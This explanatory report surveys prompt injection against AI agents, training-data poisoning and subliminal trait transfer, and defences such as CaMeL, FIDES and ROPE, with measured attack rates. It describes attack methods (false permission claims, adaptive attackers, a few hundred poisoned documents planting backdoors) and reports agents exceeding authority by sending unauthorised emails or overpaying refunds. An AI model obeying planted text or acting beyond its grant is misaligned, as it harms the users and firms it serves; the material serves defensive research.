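Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far greater than that share suggests, because many of the devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed repair by hand.

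In February 2026, the developer of Notepad++, a free text editor, disclosed that attackers had broken into the company hosting the project's website and, starting in June 2025, had redirected some users' update requests to malicious servers. Older versions of the updater did not check downloads thoroughly enough, and the project has since added stricter checks of certificates and signatures. Those checks help against someone who replaces an update on its way to the user, but they would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, in which the malicious update had a valid signature.

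An office could also delay each update so that other customers find any faults first. A one-day delay would have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, although many customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program still received the rules file immediately. The same delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because investigators exposed the malicious updates only in December 2020, about nine months after the first release. Waiting that long for every update would leave the payments computer open to flaws that attackers already know about.

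## Experiments on AI models that read untrusted content

Converting an invoice to plain text protects the software that opens it, but a language model still has to read the words. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions planted in such text, and in 2026 the best models resisted nearly all of them in their developers' tests. In experiments, slightly older models were much easier to mislead with false claims about what the user had permitted. Training data is untrusted input too, and a few hundred hostile documents have been enough to change a model's behaviour.

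### Why a model cannot enforce the boundary

With a parameterised query, a database can keep commands and data apart because it interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text. If the command is to find a supplier by name, the database only compares the text with the names on file, even when the text looks like a command.

A language model has no such separate stage, because it receives the office's rules and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. The calculation that copies the amount from the invoice into the payment record also uses the rest of the invoice as input.

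Developers add special markers to show where the user's request ends and a document begins, but the markers are also tokens. During training, a model can learn to give the text after one marker more authority than the text after another. This works most of the time, but it is a learned tendency that nothing outside the model enforces.

In a December 2025 post by David C, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Engineers can try to detect injected text, mark which text is data, or train a model to prioritise its instructions. David C accepts that these methods reduce the risk, but says they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. The assessment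 is an expert's judgement about current models, and nobody has proved that every future design must have the same weakness.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their products.

Even a perfect boundary would not be enough for many tasks. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, point out that useful outside content may contain instructions that an agent has to follow. For example, a supplier may ask an office to quote an invoice number with its payment, and the office wants its agent to do so. The agent therefore has to judge whether the supplier is entitled to decide this, and it cannot tell from the grammar of the request.

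### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Across 41 scenarios, the models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

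Opus 4.5 did worse in a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm where several of the competition's researchers work. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the competition rate. The competition rate counts every failed attempt by people still learning what worked, which probably explains much of the difference.

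Attackers can also try more than once. In the same benchmark, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but more than 99% after 100. The measured figure after 100 was 63%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others, a difference that an average rate hides. An attacker would need only a few attempts in a weak scenario but might fail 100 times in a strong one. In a real office, each failure would give the staff a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine the attack.

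The attack success rate also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop computer.

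Later models have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, gives a failure rate of 0.21% on the company's internal tests of instructions hidden in outside content, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. At the lower rate, about 21 of every 10,000 hostile messages like those in the test would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

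Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks chosen from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different safeguards, so these figures are better for comparing each company's model with its earlier model than for ranking Astra against Opus 5.

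Anthropic also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. That is a strong result, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers would try, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, whereas a real attacker can look at a failed message and write another. The attacks in the test may target weaknesses of older models that a new model no longer has. Developers can also train on similar examples, and a model may then recognise familiar attacks without becoming much better at resisting unfamiliar ones.

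OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. Its current internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the 0.21% rate may partly measure how well Astra has learned to resist GPT-Red. Gray Swan's test is more independent, but its attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, so the competitors were probably attacking earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them, including many that had appeared almost perfect in their original evaluations.

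A fixed test can still reveal serious weaknesses. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. It combined 40 tasks, such as repairing software or organising files, with 56 attacks placed in material the agents would come across as they worked. On average, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 19.6% of runs, according to a language model that judged the records. Automatic checks for particular traces of an attack, such as altered files, gave a rate of 15.4%. The 19.6% figure may be too low, because human reviewers found compromises that the language model had missed.

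The models followed the attacker in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as robust because a spending limit cut its runs short. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the attacker in 26.3% of runs, about three times the rate of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as another step in the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished might not have noticed anything wrong.

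These rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked and repeated them in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and the task the same. Only 102 worked again. The change of software probably explains part of the drop, but not necessarily all of it, because the researchers had run each combination only once and selected the successes, some of which might have failed on a second run in the original software.

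The researchers compared defences on a smaller set of 20 attacks, using tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The most effective was a written warning telling the model not to follow instructions in outside content, which reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two classifiers designed to spot unsafe conversations reduced it to about 44%. The researchers didn't change the attacks when they added the warning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the warning would work against an attacker who knew about it.

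Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how often attacks on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeed when the attacker can adapt. The user had asked the assistant only to read and summarise, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant used its tool for sending email. With a fixed set of emails, attacks succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then used an attacking model that was given the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its emails after each failure. With three runs of up to 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

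The attacking model's first email, written without any feedback, worked in 61.4% of cases. Much of the gap therefore came from writing for a particular target, and the rest from repeated attempts. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A real attacker might not know an assistant's instructions or be able to observe each result, but could develop the attack on a similar assistant first.

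### Attacks that resemble ordinary information

Most of these attacks relied on false claims about what the user had permitted. In one case, the assistant recognised the original email as an attack, but treated the permission claimed in a revised email as if the user had given it. The assistant was still following the rule that the user decides, but was mistaken about what the user had decided.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian drew the scenarios from a set of 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which claimed authority for the assistant to act in one version and was neutral in the other. The researchers combined each email with two kinds of user request. One asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing, while the other authorised a reply.

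The researchers first ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's prompt injection detectors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. Both were at a disadvantage because the emails contained none of the typical wording of an injected command, and nobody could tell from an email alone what the user had authorised. A better detector of suspicious wording would have the same problem.

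Training against prompt injection did not help in this experiment either. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injected instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary model still sent an email in 54.0% of cases where the message claimed authority and 49.8% of neutral cases. SecAlign sent one in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. Neither model sent an email in a separate test of 4,300 human-written attacks of a more conventional kind. When asked to flag suspicious content, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of these attacks, while the ordinary model flagged 89.8%.

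The experiment tested one training method on one model, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler situation, in which an assistant should never act on outside content. Their assistant was allowed to act on it when the user or a verifiable policy gave permission. Even so, the results show that a model can get better at rejecting one kind of attack and still be poor at judging what it is allowed to do.

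Zhang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, define prompt injection by who has the authority to decide something. In one of their 90 test cases, an agent resolves a dispute over damaged goods. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, the attack has succeeded, even though the agent used the right tool for the assigned task.

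The attacks in each case aimed at the same harmful result but misled the agent about different things. An attack could misstate the agent's goal, the rule for making the decision, the consequences of an action, the options available, the meaning of a record or the current facts. The experiment tested five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against the attacks with and without a filter that tried to detect and remove manipulative text.

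| What the attack misstated | Success without a defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter stopped most attacks that tried to change the agent's goal, the kind that earlier benchmarks mainly tested. It stopped only about a third of those that misstated the facts, and even fewer of those that misinterpreted a record. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect, and the general pattern held. A defence that restricted the agent's tools barely helped, because the agent needed the same tool to pay the correct refund.

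The agents could have avoided all of these mistakes, because each case included an authoritative record they could consult. That makes the benchmark easier than the case of the supplier's changed bank account, where the supplier is normally the authority on its own details and a forged notice may look identical to a genuine one. Zhang and colleagues classify such a false claim as misinformation and exclude it from the benchmark. An agent usually needs independent evidence to detect it.

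Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In 300 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a user delegate one kind of work to an agent, which later received a request for something else. With no earlier exchanges to refer to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request in 29.9% of scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. After a history of legitimate requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of proper requests, so they had not become reluctant to act in general. But an attacker who could influence the early exchanges might give the agent a false idea of what was normal.

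In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained one request that the user had authorised and one that required the agent to write to an outsider without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. An accounts office could similarly tell its agent that new bank details always need a clerk's approval. The experiment didn't include an attacker who falsely claimed that approval had already been given, so the rule might work less well against a thief.

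### Training data that outsiders can write

Before a model is put to use, it is trained on an enormous amount of text from the web and elsewhere. Developers need this text, but nobody can check all of it by hand. Data poisoning means adding material to the training set so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

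Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase. The backdoor was harmless by design.

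The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's roughly 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Doubling the amount of clean data would therefore give a developer little protection.

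The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They did not test models as large as today's leading ones, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is simpler than one that makes an agent pay the wrong supplier. Later training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. An attacker must also get the documents into the training set, and one who can only publish them on the web cannot be sure that a developer will collect them.

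In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed a limit to finding poisoned documents by looking for suspicious content. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same underlying model as the teacher. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training on the numbers and about 60% of the time afterwards.

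The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that earlier training had made prone to harmful answers, and removed numbers with sinister associations. The student then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Traits also passed to students through computer code and written reasoning. In Lampson's terms, the training data was a legitimate channel that carried more than its users intended.

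The student has to be closely related to the teacher for this to work well. When the two started from different underlying models, the trait usually did not transfer. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a theorem, and a simple version takes only a few steps. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher's training has shifted its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student learns to copy those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first small step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the step's size. Multiplying the two shifts together, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives

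Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The total is never negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, and usually moves at least partly in the same direction. This is true whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its J no longer matches the teacher's and the argument fails. The theorem covers only a small step and doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will transfer, so the experiments were necessary.

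Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues adapted the effect to more ordinary text and reported that it passed between different models and survived when another model paraphrased every example. The studies used different kinds of data, so both results may be right, but a developer could not safely rely on paraphrasing alone.

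Subliminal learning matters even without an attacker, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on the output of a related model may pass on a fault that nobody has noticed. Checking where the data came from and which model produced it would help more than reading it.

### Which routes training has narrowed

Training has made the most progress against planted instructions. Besides the lower attack rates, OpenAI reports a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A line hidden in a CV is now much less likely to influence a recruiter's model than it was in 2025, if the recruiter uses one of the better models. The remaining failures still matter to anyone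 who receives many hostile messages.

Progress against false information is harder to establish because the strongest evidence of weakness comes from models older than Astra and Opus 5. Newer models may be better at consulting the right record or remembering what a user has allowed. Training can teach an agent to do both, but, as the indistinguishability theorem implies, it cannot supply a fact the agent has no way to check. An office with a perfectly trained agent would still need to confirm a supplier's new account by some other means.

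Software flaws are largely outside the model's control. Training the model does not fix the program that unpacks an invoice before the model reads it, and a file that exploits a flaw in that program can take over the computer without influencing the model.

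## Agent designs that limit what untrusted content can change

Even well-trained models follow some planted instructions, so some engineers use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. In tests, the best of these designs have stopped all or nearly all attempts to hijack an agent's actions, but they also stop agents from doing a good deal of legitimate work. Paying invoices is a difficult case because the payment has to depend on the invoice, which is untrusted.

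### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger who emails it use its internal tools, so a model that reads the stranger's email shouldn't have those tools either.

This is Biba's low-water mark with people's permissions in place of integrity levels. As with Biba's version, the payments agent can't pay an invoice once it has opened it. On a strict reading, it can't look up the matching order either, because the sender has no access to the office's records. The agent can still extract the figures and pass them to a clerk.

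Starting a fresh copy of the model doesn't solve the problem if the new copy reads the old one's notes, since the invoice may have influenced those notes. The rule restricts little when the sender is entitled to what the agent does. For example, a shop's agent that reads a message from a logged-in customer can safely show that customer's own orders. But the rule excludes any job in which an agent acts on a stranger's message with authority the stranger lacks, such as paying bills or answering email from the user's account.

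### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

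The trifecta deals only with stolen secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful changes, such as a false payment. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. Each version blocks the theft but lacks something users want.

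The payments agent needs all three properties, because it reads invoices, has access to the bank details and writes payment orders. Meta's rule therefore forbids it to work unsupervised and requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also switch from one permitted pair of properties to another partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently disable outside communication before opening internal systems. That would suit someone comparing web pages with private files, but it wouldn't suit the accounts office, which has to send payment orders at the end.

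### CaMeL and the plan an invoice cannot rewrite

Both of these rules treat the agent as a whole. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, instead tracks individual pieces of data. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models.

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to pay today's invoice from the paper supplier. A "privileged" model reads this request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, which might look like this:

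```
invoice = read_invoice("paper supplier", today)
amount = ask_second_model("find the total", invoice)
write_payment(account_on_file("paper supplier"), amount)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line and stores each result. On the second line, it gives the invoice to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. An instruction hidden in the invoice can change only the value that model returns. The privileged model never receives the invoice, so the hidden instruction can't cause it to add another payment.

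Separating the models is not enough, because a correct plan can still use a false value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the example that exposed this flaw in the 2023 design. A user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in some meeting notes and send him a document. An attacker who can influence the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead, and the agent then sends the document there.

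CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so the amount in the example counts as coming from the invoice. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The office could require that account numbers come from its own records, and let the amount come from the invoice as long as it doesn't exceed the order. If the manager had asked the agent to pay whatever account the invoice gave, the policy would have refused or asked a clerk.

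Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state precisely what this guarantees. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. If *u* is the request, *E* the trusted descriptions and *x* everything the agent reads from outside, then

plan = G(*u*, *E*)

tool calls = plan(*x*)

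Since G does not depend on *x*, no invoice can add a step to the plan. In information-flow terms, the plan has noninterference with respect to the invoice. The payment does not, because an invoice can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows and change the values used in each step. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call complies with the office's policies, but if there are none, only the guarantee about the plan remains.

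CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover every attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL doesn't try to stop attacks that change only text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two covert channels that could leak private data despite the labels.

CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and messaging environments. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

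Other researchers have found larger drawbacks to CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks. In a 2026 comparison reported in *ToolFence*, CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters because it has to write whole programs. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks require agents to revise their plans as they go. Stronger models than these four, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, might do better, but a plan fixed in advance is poorly suited to such tasks.

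### Microsoft's labelled conversations

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent choose its next step after each result instead of writing its whole program in advance. Software labels the conversation as it grows, giving each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the list of people who may read it. Combining a trusted item with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read the result of combining them.

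If a simple agent tracked labels in this way, one untrusted email would make its whole conversation untrusted. A policy that allows payments only from trusted conversations would then block every later payment, as the low-water mark does. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have an isolated second model answer a question about it. The main model can also read the variable itself, but that makes the conversation untrusted.

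FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The office could then decide that a yes/no answer about an invoice is safe enough to act on, although that answer can still trigger a large payment.

Costa and colleagues prove that the design prevents secret data from flowing directly to places where the policy forbids it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the order of the agent's actions. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect bar an agent from writing anything public after using any tool that might read a secret.

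The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The percentages below are the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks. The last column gives the number of successful attacks in a separate test, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
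| Simple agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Simple agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks, the simple agent with checks 42%, and FIDES with checks 50%. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the lead of FIDES over the simple agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

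The last column contains zeros partly because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. But an office has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where an attack will come from.

### Narrower agents

Some jobs don't need a general-purpose agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They describe six patterns for more limited agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

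In the most restrictive pattern, the action selector, the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service agent could, for example, send a customer a link to their last order. Because the agent never reads the order, nothing written in it could mislead the agent, but the agent also couldn't answer a question about it.

A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted content. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, although it can change what the email says. CaMeL takes this further by replacing the list with a program.

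In another pattern, an isolated model examines each document separately and returns only a very limited answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounting department. For each file, the isolated model reports only whether it is an invoice. The most a hostile file can do is be wrongly counted as an invoice, and its sender could get the same result by supplying a real one. The same pattern would limit the damage from a hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV. The instruction might improve that applicant's own result, but it couldn't affect how the model read anyone else's CV.

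### Results against attackers who adapt

In the AutoDojo experiments, Ma and colleagues used a language model to improve each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the improved attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. CaMeL was much less vulnerable to rewording because its checks depend on where a value came from, which rewording doesn't change.

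Narisetty and colleagues tested a different defence, Progent, in June 2026. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. Ordinary software checks the calls, but a language model writes the rules and can update them as the agent works. The researchers ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the study three times.

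Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then adapted the attack to target the model that writes the rules, and 2.6% of attempts succeeded. They suggest that the changes meant to mislead the rule-writing model also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the lower figure may partly reflect a weaker attack. In one of the three environments, no attack had succeeded even without Progent.

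Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but it reported these drawbacks and described the result as preliminary. Stronger adaptive attacks have been more successful against Progent, with 7.7% succeeding in the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini.

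ROPE, published in August 2026, tries to recover some of the lost work by tailoring its rules to each request. It checks the values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Depending on the task, a recipient may have to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's own protected records. A language model chooses the rule using only the request and other trusted information, and ordinary software enforces it. The agent remains free to change its plan.

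Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE never accepts a value for these fields that appears only in text an attacker could have written, provided the platform identifies sources correctly and the list of sensitive values is complete. On AgentDyn, 0.2% to 0.3% of fixed attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and adapting the attacks made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks under ROPE, 46.7% without a defence, 18.3% with the next-best strong defence and 6.7% with Progent. ROPE's designers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

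### When the right value is only in the invoice

One of ROPE's failures closely resembles the accounts office's problem. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The agent found the genuine bill, but the account number appeared nowhere else. ROPE refused the payment because it had no trusted source for the number, and it would have refused a thief's account number for the same reason.

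In runs without an attacker, ROPE blocked at least one action in 96 of the tasks that failed. In 83 of those, the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. The indistinguishability theorem implies that some such failures are unavoidable if the agent has no other evidence. ROPE refuses some honest bills to avoid paying forged ones.

The 51 attacks that still succeeded across both benchmarks used fields that had to stay open. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a link, into a message to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to outside content. CaMeL has the same limit. If its policy lets an invoice supply the amount, an attacker can change that amount with a false invoice.

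### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

An agent can plan for a choice that it expects. If a user asks it to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the plan can include one branch for each answer. A request to do everything on a to-do list is much harder to plan for, because it doesn't specify the actions.

Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. This was true of only 5% of the workspace tasks, but about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES opened the file, it marked the conversation as untrusted, and its policy blocked the payment. The researchers consider most of these failures intended behavior, although users may still see a blocked payment they requested as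 a failure.

Such tasks are also the most dangerous for an unprotected agent. In AutoDojo's tests of GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for more specific requests. A more precise request can therefore make the agent both safer and more likely to complete the task. "Pay the paper supplier's invoice if it matches order 118" gives the invoice much less influence over what the agent does than "deal with today's post".

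### Labels and policies that people have to get right

These guarantees hold only if the labels are correct. Most designs treat user input as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker may trick a user into pasting hostile text into a request. They also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

Labels can also get lost when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary to go to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database led the messaging agent to email the summary to an outsider as well, even though each agent kept to its own plan. The database text had reached the messaging agent inside the coordinator's request, and the messaging agent treated everything in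 that request as trusted.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with the fix. Although 0.2% is low, CaMeL's guarantee no longer held in that setup, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The fixed system completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

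Policies are difficult to write too. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can check a plan against rules before the agent does anything, and return a failed plan to the model for correction. One of its example rules is

always: send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

The rule would block every payment whose amount comes from an invoice, because that amount is tainted. The accounts office could comply by taking the amount from its own order and using the invoice only as a signal to pay, but it then couldn't pay for anything whose price it didn't know in advance, such as electricity.

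Rules that are too loose can let attacks succeed. When Ma and colleagues changed ROPE to accept any value from anywhere in the agent's environment, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 30.6% of the time. Using a cheaper model to choose the rules raised the rate from 0.3% to as much as 5.8%. They could reduce the rate to zero by preventing the model from relaxing any default rule, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks.

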